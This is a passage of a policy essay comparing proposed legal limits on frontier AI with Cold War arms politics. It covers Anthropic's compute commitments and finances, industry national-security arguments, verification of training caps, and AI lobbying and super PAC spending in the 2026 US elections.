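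| Period | Commitments | Revenue if growth stops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $67.8 billion | –$2.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $220.4 billion | –$160.5 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $1,017 billion | +$568 billion |

The shortfall by the end of 2030 would be about $163 billion, before staff and other costs. Those costs ran at roughly $12 billion a year in cash in the first half of 2026, which would add about $50 billion over the period. The total, $213 billion, is less than the $249 billion Anthropic had after its listing. On these rough figures, the company could stop growing completely and still have about $36 billion left at the start of 2031.

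A fall in revenue would be more dangerous. If revenue dropped by a fifth and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of money before the end of 2030 unless it canceled the SpaceX contract or raised more. Revenue could fall that far if customers moved to cheaper models that the limit did not cover.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. The calculation is consistent with that. But he was talking about uncertain demand, and the forecasts probably don't account for a law that stops the company from offering better models.

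If Anthropic's growth stopped, its shareholders could lose most of their investment long before the company ran out of cash to pay its suppliers. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its yearly revenue. Lockheed Martin was worth less than twice its revenue at the end of 2024. People who buy Lockheed shares are paying mostly for steady orders, while Anthropic's shareholders are paying for growth that has yet to happen.

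### Which assets keep their value

How a limit on AI would affect investors depends on what it restricts. Rockwell's B-1 production line was designed for one type of aircraft, which had one customer. Most of the chips that train AI models can also run finished models for customers, so they would still have a profitable use under a cap on the largest training runs.

There is good evidence that Anthropic currently has other work for chips that a cap on training would free. Rijo reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute rented at short notice, although such capacity costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic would not have done that if it had spare chips, and it could have rented less if a cap on training had freed some of its own capacity.

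It is less clear whether inference could use all of the computing capacity. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The second figure probably includes other research costs, because Zinner puts all compute and infrastructure at 55 percent of revenue, or about $9.0 billion. Subtracting the $2.4 billion for serving customers would leave about $6.6 billion for research, nearly three-quarters of the total. Inference would have to almost quadruple to fill all that capacity.

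However, a cap on the largest training runs would leave much of the research unaffected. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. If Anthropic is similar, such a cap would free a modest share of its chips at first. Anthropic would lose more later if customers saw no reason to pay more for models that had stopped improving.

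If a cap on total compute allowed the chips already in use but few new ones, the owners of those chips might even gain, because scarce capacity rents for more. Chipmakers and builders of unfinished data centers would lose. The three big cloud contracts require payment only as suppliers deliver the capacity, according to Sean, so Anthropic would presumably owe nothing for a data center that the law prevented from opening. But if the cap were lower than the amount already installed, some chips would sit idle while Anthropic kept paying the minimum for them.

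If a company were banned from releasing more capable models, it could keep its chips in use only while its older models had enough customers. It could not recover the cost of the new model through sales, though it might still profit from using the model internally. The worst case for investors is a recall of products already on sale, like the June export order, because revenue stops immediately while the company still has bills to pay.

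| Limit | Chips and data centers | Models on sale | Models in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Keep most of their value | Sell for longer before becoming outdated | Lose their value above the cap |
| Cap on total compute | Gain value inside the cap and lose it outside | Keep selling, but cannot serve many more users | Take longer and cost more |
| Ban on releasing more capable models | Keep their value while older models sell | Keep selling | Earn nothing from customers |
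| Recall of models on sale | Stand idle without a permitted substitute | Earn nothing during the recall | Lose value if the recall covers similar models |

Some limits would delay a product without destroying its value. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei has proposed blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security catch up. Investors could tolerate such a delay more easily than a permanent cap if they believed companies could meet the conditions.

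Shareholders could find it harder to accept a ban on AI that builds better AI, even if it left every chip in use. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that such self-improvement is the core of its business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the ban would remove a large part of what shareholders thought they were buying.

### Borrowed money and the wider economy

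Cloud companies have begun to borrow heavily to build data centers. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon each sold bonds worth $15 billion or more in the autumn of 2025. Before Anthropic's listing a year later, some investors feared that AI had become a bubble, ABC News reports.

Some AI financing is also circular, meaning a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it. Google buys shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic commits to spend a much larger sum on Google's cloud. The commitment gives Google a reason to build more data centers. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, Google could lose money on both its shares and its cloud contract.

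A government may hesitate to impose a limit on AI companies that could set off a financial crisis. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) warn that the state may lose power over an AI provider that becomes too big to fail. They are mainly concerned about monopoly and think circular financing may make the market more concentrated. Debt could also weaken the state's power without a monopoly, since companies that owe money to one another can be too big to fail as a group.

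Lockheed's troubles in 1971 put two dozen banks at risk, which helped it win a loan guarantee from Congress. A failure among the leading AI companies would affect far more lenders, as well as the pension funds that own shares in those companies. The government might also have to rescue AI companies from the effects of its own law, which it did not have to do for Lockheed.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon could probably repay their bonds even if AI earned less than expected, because they make large profits from advertising, software and retail. A limit might make a crisis less likely if it came early enough to discourage borrowing. It would do more harm after companies had borrowed the money and built the data centers, so a government worried about debt has a reason to impose the limit sooner, or at least to announce it well before it takes effect.

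### Whether investors would resist

The mechanism behind the third lesson is also present in AI, and is probably stronger there than it was in the arms industry. Under a general ban, an AI company would still owe its suppliers for years and would probably receive no compensation, unlike a contractor whose weapon is canceled.

Even with commitments on this scale, Anthropic's management still supports some limits. Amodei proposed blocking some training less than two weeks after the listing, when the company had promised suppliers more than $900 billion. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic treats most of its plan for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, as something the whole industry has to do together. Its finances would lead one to expect this, because if Anthropic slowed down alone, customers could leave for a competitor while its bills stayed the same. A rule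 for everyone would remove much of that danger. Heavy commitments therefore seem to increase a company's resistance to acting alone more than its resistance to a shared rule, although one company is slim evidence.

Investors might even welcome a shared limit if it let companies spend less. On the estimate above, Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 would have been a profit of almost $6 billion without any research computing. OpenAI has a stronger reason to want a limit. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts its third-quarter operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, which implies a loss of about $13.6 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Each company spends heavily on new models partly because the others do. American cigarette makers were in a similar position with advertising before Congress banned their television and radio ads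 from 1971. They spent less on advertising the following year, without having to worry that a rival would take advantage.

However, AI companies would see the savings slowly, because they owe minimum payments whether or not they use the chips. The savings also might not make up for lost growth in a company worth 26 times its revenue.

The only direct evidence is a rise in Anthropic's share price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped when it announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next model. The shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, but Pejic attributes this instead to the news that Anthropic had joined a major stock index and that its models might have broken some encryption standards. A voluntary delay of at least six weeks is also very different from a binding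 cap. At most, the episode suggests that shareholders don't panic over a short pause.

The fourth lesson holds better for the owners of data centers than for the companies that train models. The owners can earn much the same income from inference as from training, so the government does not have to arrange new orders for them as it did for contractors. Inference is a weaker substitute for a company whose shareholders have paid for future models, or for researchers who joined to build them. Chipmakers have the weakest substitute, because customers with enough chips for inference do not need to buy more. Nvidia and its suppliers may therefore oppose a cap on compute more strongly than the AI companies do, even though the cap would apply to their customers.

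## National-security arguments made by commercial companies

A company that would lose money under a limit can argue that the limit would weaken the country, which is more persuasive than complaining about its own losses. Defense contractors argued this way during the Cold War and AI companies do so now, but the contractors' claims were usually narrower and easier to check.

### From a missile gap to an AI race

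A contractor typically argued that the country needed a particular weapon to meet a particular threat. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a vice president of Convair, helped Senator Stuart Symington argue that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet missile program. The next year Symington predicted that the Soviet Union would have 3,000 long-range missiles within three years. If he was right, the United States needed many more long-range missiles like the Atlas, which Convair built.

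US officials could check claims about the size of the Soviet missile force. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, and in September 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The Air Force still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara believed Congress would not accept fewer. Disproving a security claim therefore did not always stop the purchases it had justified.

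Government officials also make such claims, sometimes to the companies that will profit. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* describes a speech in which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, promoted a new generation of weapons to contractors. She promised to counter the Chinese military's "mass with mass of our own", a slogan that still refers to forces analysts can count.

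AI companies and their investors more often argue that the country's overall lead in AI is a security asset, and therefore that anything that slows American companies helps China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many examples. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan that year, citing the rivalry as a reason to build data centers faster, increase government use of AI, and loosen copyright rules on training data.

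Allies of AI companies have also used the national-security argument against international cooperation. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for joint work on AI rules. Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, responded that Chinese propaganda was trying "to convince Americans to stop building data centers" and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it.

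Companies that agree America must beat China disagree about how. Anthropic's Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia calls such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic buys chips and Nvidia sells them. Both may be sincere, but the argument about beating China gives a government little guidance when it is used to support opposite policies.

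### Why a general lead is hard to check

An Air Force requirement for a bomber specified things like range and payload, so President Carter could compare the B-1 with a cheaper alternative. Nobody has defined how large a lead in AI the United States needs, in which abilities, or for how long. Without such a definition, nobody can show that a lead is large enough, so a company can oppose almost any delay on national-security grounds.

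There is also no equivalent of a count of enemy weapons to settle whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Chips, investment, test scores and published plans each measure something different. Transformer points out that China's main plan for applying AI across its economy never mentions AGI. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI, and a secret military program would not appear in a published plan. The evidence makes an all-out Chinese race to AGI look doubtful, but it does not show that China would stay behind if American companies slowed down.

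Even if China caught up, the military consequences would be uncertain. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI is unlikely to let one country conquer another that has nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to be confident of stopping every form of retaliation, and even a perfect missile defense would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, a danger the United States and China share.

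His argument is strong on conquest but applies less to espionage, cyberattacks or economic power, where a country could gain a lot without risking nuclear war. Still, it is a good reason to ask companies exactly what a rival could do with a lead. The Nation (2025) adds that earlier predictions of permanent American nuclear superiority were wishful thinking. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States.

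Belief in an AI race can also intensify it. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that Trump's AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

The claim that slowing down helps a rival is most plausible when only one country slows down. It is therefore a stronger objection to an American law than to an agreement that also binds China. The argument works against such an agreement only if China could cheat without being caught, or if equal limits would hurt the United States more than China.

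### When states can verify limits on dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer a theory of when states can detect cheating on arms control agreements without unacceptable drawbacks. They note that every modern agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why some negotiations fail. They look instead at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

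Distinguishability is how easily states can tell a technology's military and civilian uses apart. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the difference is hard to see, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections.

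Vaynman and Volpe use the term "integration" for how widely a country uses a technology. The more integrated the technology is, the more an inspector can learn about things the agreement does not cover. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory might discover weaknesses in other military drones, or commercial secrets about power systems. A government may therefore refuse such an inspection even if it is obeying the agreement.

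| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Possible with limited monitoring: warships, aircraft | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods for a total of 29 cases. In five cases, the technology was widely used and its military uses were hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Of those five, only biological weapons led to an agreement, and that agreement has no verification system.

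Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so American officials wanted inspections of both, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centers. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections in the SALT negotiations.

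Spacecraft became able to approach and dock with satellites, so they could repair a satellite or wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of prohibited systems. The Americans insisted it was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration said in a 1984 report that they could expose sensitive information about other space systems.

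Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to have the worst prospects for arms control. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the software, and both armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of which systems they have, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

This is a serious warning, but it does not prove that AI agreements are impossible. The theory deliberately leaves out politics and the balance of power. The study also excluded technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, because states have less reason to limit them. AI resembles those technologies in some ways, so the 29 cases are an imperfect guide to it.

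### Why a cap on training is easier to verify

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is about military uses of AI. A cap on all large training runs would cover both military and civilian models, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would limit the amount of computation used for training, with compliance verified by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. According to the paper, the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

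Inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in the Perry World House collection that outside signs, such as a data center's appearance, probably would not be enough. He suggests accounting for computing power instead. Each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second, so if a company can show what most of its chips were doing, it could have used little computing power for a secret project.

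Such records might also reveal how a laboratory works. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Vaynman and Volpe's ideas to data centers and places these facilities between missiles and biotechnology. Data centers are large and visible, but the same machines may serve customers, scientists and spies. An inspector could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power or how its best company trains models. Daley fears a vicious circle in which governments restrict inspections to protect secrets, opponents say the remaining uncertainty makes the agreement unverifiable, and the stricter inspections they demand threaten more secrets.

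In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty was acceptable. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

How hard companies fight a limit also depends on what it restricts. A ban on certain military uses would leave most of their business unaffected, but other countries could hardly check compliance. Compliance would be easier to check with a cap on large training runs, but the cap would restrict the companies' main commercial products. Missile negotiators faced less of this problem because a country could limit its missiles and still launch satellites.

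### The case that limits would help China

Dodge and Hochberg argued forcefully against AI agreements in July 2026. They think a treaty would bind the United States more than China, because American courts would make American companies obey it while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own restrictions had no effect. They also argue that China is behind in leading models and advanced chips, so slowing everyone else would give it time to catch up. They want the United States to deny China the inputs it needs and to develop AI as fast as possible.

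The companies cite many failures of existing controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organizations trying to use restricted American chips through cloud services. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code software to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded.

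These failures also count against Dodge and Hochberg's own policy. To deny China computing power, the United States would have to track hardware, cloud access and the chips already sold. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training would need much of the same information, and China would have agreed to provide some of it. Yet Dodge and Hochberg say computing time is not amenable to inspections or ceilings. They do have a reply, which is that even a leaky export ban slows China somewhat, while a treaty that only Americans obeyed would slow only the United States.

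The Soviet record partly supports these arguments. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons program, and Western governments did not understand its scale for well over a decade. But when it built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty, American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. These two cases fit Vaynman and Volpe's theory better than the view that all agreements with an adversary must fail. A cap on training would be most defensible if illegal runs needed something as conspicuous as a radar, and less so if developers learned to train dangerous models with few chips.

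Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that Western control over the key inputs to AI could last another five to ten years. If so, the United States has more to offer in a negotiation now than it will later. Daley explains that it might still refuse because a leader that expects a decisive and lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring, even though countries that are behind have good reason to want it.

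### The case that the argument serves companies

The AI Now Institute (2025) calls the idea of a race with China a critical asset for American AI companies. This idea brings them government support, makes demands for accountability look harmful to the nation, and could persuade officials that the companies are too strategically important to fail. Companies and their allies have cited the race to oppose a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a proposed law on AI accountability, none of which would have capped how capable AI could become. That record is a better reason than the profit motive alone to be suspicious of the companies' national-security arguments.

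Some of the profit comes from military contracts. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet won about $28 billion in awards from 2018 to 2022, according to *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González, 2024), an anthropologist's paper for Brown University's Costs of War project. Venture capital firms reportedly put nearly $100 billion into defense technology startups from 2021 through 2023, 40 percent more than in the previous seven years combined. González expects the result to be expensive weapons that are unpredictable and unsafe.

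This explanation fits some companies much better than others. The three technology giants had combined revenue of more than $3.6 trillion over those five years, and the awards equaled less than 1 percent of it. Palantir depends far more on government orders. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited the threat from China in 2024 when he called for the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster, with less regulation (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). For companies that sell mainly to businesses and consumers, freedom from regulation is probably worth more than military contracts.

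Investors have also made money from the argument. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay warning that the race to superintelligence would decide the future of the free world. He then started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centers. According to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), the fund reached $45 billion before it collapsed in July 2026. The fund is as much a sign of sincerity as of self-interest, because Aschenbrenner stood to gain if others believed him and to lose if he was wrong.

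The government sometimes acts on the national-security argument against companies' wishes, which critics have to explain. AI Now acknowledges that export controls closed a huge market to American chip companies and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. Officials would hardly have imposed such costs if the race were only a sales pitch. But officials' support for the argument is not fully independent of the industry. Transformer notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission that urged tighter controls in 2021, and that several of Trump's AI advisers came from technology investing. Transformer's own main funder has close links to Anthropic.

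The evidence best supports the limited criticism that companies have applied the national-security argument to privacy and copyright rules without showing how those rules would affect the military balance. China is a real competitor, and some limits on companies could help it.

### How a security claim can invite state control

A defense contractor took little risk in calling its weapon vital to the nation, because the government already controlled its sales and exports. An AI company has more freedom to lose, because if its product is as important as it says, a government will ask why private executives should decide who may use it.

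The economist Noah Smith wrote Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He writes that people in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect AI to become as powerful as nuclear weapons, and that no state would let a private company own a nuclear bomb. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks the United States would have good reason to destroy a company that built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that if AI companies eliminated office jobs and also refused to help the military, the result would be "the nationalization of our technology".

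Thompson and Smith are right that a company cannot easily claim such power and then ask the government to leave it alone. But they move quickly from what AI may become to what a government should do now, and Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the US military. They also do not show that the government may use any method it likes. The government could, for example, pass a general law instead of punishing one company.

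A government that believed AI would decide the balance of power might take over the leading laboratories to speed up their work, as the United States did with atomic research during the Second World War. But the comparison with nuclear weapons also helps people who want a treaty, since the danger of those weapons led the superpowers to negotiate limits on them. A company that uses the comparison to win support cannot control which conclusion a government draws.

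### Who could check the claims

The fifth lesson calls for a check by an expert whose income is not at stake. During the Cold War, the US government had its own satellites, intelligence analysts and nuclear weapons laboratories. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes a "vast infrastructure for strategic policy analysis" that supported the nuclear agreements of that period.

Some of those experts were not neutral. RAND, the best-known research institute on nuclear strategy, began as a project at Douglas Aircraft in 1946 and later depended heavily on Air Force money. In 1961, the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, still estimated Soviet strength to be higher than other agencies did. The government corrected its estimate of the missile gap because several agencies with different interests could examine the same photographs.

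The government has less expertise of its own in AI than in defense, because private companies build nearly all the leading models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models, but they rely partly on developers for access. AI Now objects that companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped set the standards these bodies use. Many people in the industry want the government to have more capacity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

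Some evidence is easier to get than it was in the Cold War, because anyone can download many of China's best models. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they trailed American ones. Such tests can show whether a rival's public models are catching up, but intelligence agencies have to investigate unreleased models, military plans, and what China would do under an agreement.

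Governments have weaker expertise on AI than they had on weapons, even though some of the evidence is better, and they have less time to apply it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules. Daley proposes that scientists, companies and security agencies start testing verification methods before negotiations begin, with disclosed funding and independent replication. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and its methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the work took two decades.

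## Jobs, campaign money and users as sources of influence

Independent experts can tell Congress whether a security claim is true, but legislators also answer to voters, donors and local employers. During the Cold War, contractors influenced legislators through all three. AI companies provide fewer local jobs, but unlike contractors, they have a very large number of users.

### The iron triangle

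*The Politics of Defense Contracting* (1981), by the political scientist Gordon Adams, gives the standard account of contractor influence. It describes an "iron triangle" of Congress, the Pentagon and the defense industry. An armed service wanted a new weapon and needed Congress to pay for it. Members of the armed services and appropriations committees wanted work for their districts. A contractor wanted the order, and could offer the service a design and the committee members campaign contributions and jobs in their districts. Outsiders had trouble breaking into this exchange because all three gained from it.

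Adams traces the influence of eight large contractors, including Boeing and Rockwell, through their Washington offices, their political action committees, the officials they hired and their seats on federal advisory committees. The advisory seats mattered because a company that knew what a military service was planning could suggest a requirement that its own design met, years before Congress voted.

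Contractors also hired many retired officers. In 1969, Senator William Proxmire reported that the hundred largest contractors employed 2,072 former officers with the rank of colonel or Navy captain and above, almost three times as many as a decade earlier. An officer who hopes for such a job may be lenient with a future employer. But contractors may also hire officers for their expertise, such as knowledge of aircraft, and we can't tell from the totals how much each factor matters.

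Jobs gave contractors a way to influence legislators who had no interest in defense. In the mid-1970s Rockwell asked its employees and more than 3,000 suppliers in 48 states to tell Congress how losing the B-1 would hurt them. President Carter canceled production anyway.

Campaign gifts are still closely correlated with votes. Semler calculates in *Congress ignores public opinion, approves $901 billion military bill* that legislators who voted for the 2026 military bill had received an average of $57,000 from military contractors in the previous election cycle, compared with $14,000 for those who voted against it. But contractors prefer to give to people who already support military spending and to members of the committees that handle it, so the same gap would appear even if no gift had changed a vote.

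### What the voting studies found

Political scientists have tried to separate these influences by studying recorded votes. They typically take a vote on a weapon and test which facts about the legislators best predict how they voted. These facts include how much of the work goes to a legislator's state or district, and the legislator's ideology, usually scored from votes on many other issues.

Richard Fleisher (1985) found in *Economic Benefit, Ideology, and Senate Voting on the B-1 Bomber* that ideology predicted senators' votes much better than their states' share of the contracts did. James Lindsay (1990) reached a similar conclusion in *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* about a wider set of strategic weapons, which conservatives tended to support and liberals to oppose wherever the factories were.

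Benjamin Fordham questions how much this proves in a later paper, *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues*. He argues that earlier researchers defined economic interest too narrowly, because they counted the money a state earned from military goods and services but ignored its stake in the wider aims of national security policy. He also points out that the effect of ideology on Senate votes changed greatly between 1947 and 2000, the period he tested, so a result from the 1970s or 1980s may not hold for other decades.

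Rebecca Thorpe argues in *The American Warfare State* that a district with few other industries depends far more on defense spending. Most studies missed this because they assumed that a defense dollar matters equally wherever it is spent. An aircraft plant that would be one employer among many in a large city may support most of a small town's economy, and the town's representative can hardly vote against its funding. A study that averages the two places will understate the pressure on that representative.

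Local opinion, as well as local contracts, influences how members of Congress vote on defense spending. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels (1991) examined House votes on defense spending in 1981, at the start of President Reagan's buildup. Representatives whose constituents wanted more spending voted for more of it, even after Bartels allowed for other influences. He estimated that this public demand, from which contractors profited, added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent, to the next year's military budget.

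Voting studies can't detect influence on decisions that never reach a vote, such as which requirement the Air Force writes or which weapon a committee quietly leaves out of a bill. Lindsay's *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* gets closer to these decisions by looking at committees as well as floor votes, with case studies of programs such as the Trident submarine and the MX missile. A contractor's help is also more valuable to a legislator in committee, where few voters are watching and he risks less by giving something in return.

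The studies may also miss influence on the vote itself. If a company has suppliers in 48 states, almost every senator has jobs to protect, so researchers have few senators without such jobs to compare them with. The local economy also partly shapes ideology, because a district full of defense workers is likely to elect someone who favors military spending. Some ideology scores include votes on weapons, which makes ideology look like a better predictor than it is.

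Even a small effect can decide a close vote. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to block Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, and the amendment failed. If local contracts had changed only one senator's vote, they would have saved the program, even though their effect would have looked negligible in a statistical study.

Defense contracts seem to have rarely turned an opponent of a weapon into a supporter. They mattered more to undecided legislators, in districts with little other work, and in decisions that attracted no public attention.

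### AI lobbyists in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

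Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years.

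These sums are very small for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of the year cost about two cents for every $100 of revenue, so it could afford many times more. The companies also have many bills to lobby on. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

Spending totals don't show what a company asked for. Nvidia and Anthropic, for example, disagree about export controls on chips. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that governments should be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Some of the $7.5 million therefore pays for lobbyists working against each other.

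AI companies have started to build the personal ties that Adams described. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024. The next year the Army commissioned four technology executives, including people from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, as reserve officers. But the companies have no equivalent of the armed services committees, whose members gain standing when the military grows. Several committees share responsibility for AI, including those for commerce, the courts and foreign affairs. The industry therefore has no natural protector in Congress, though the division gives lobbyists more places to stop a bill.

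### Money in the 2026 elections

AI donors have spent far more on elections than on lobbying. They mostly used super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the donors followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had built a large fund to punish critics and reward allies in both parties.

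The biggest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It advocates light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the network's main donors, with $25 million each, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

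Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in two equal donations in February and July 2026. Anthropic's terms forbid using either donation to influence an election, but the money pays for educational work that other donors would otherwise have to fund. Amodei separately gave the network $1 million, Sledge reports. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

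*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million of election spending by AI-focused super PACs up to November 6. Groups that favored light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favored stricter rules or attacked the industry's allies spent $44.4 million. Stan cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Neither figure includes most spending by nonprofits, which don't have to disclose as much.

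In the recorded election spending, the AI safety side had more money than its opponents, contrary to a common belief about the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That may be closer to the truth for lobbying.

| Network | Main backers | Aim | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
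| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, one national rulebook | Lost its three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic (not for elections), Amodei, AI researchers | Binding safeguards | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry workers, teachers' unions | Make AI money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
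| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaign veterans | Defeat allies of the industry | All six of its targets lost |

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. In June, the industry-funded group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

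Leading the Future then became much more cautious. A week before the November election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to Stan, Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. The most it spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

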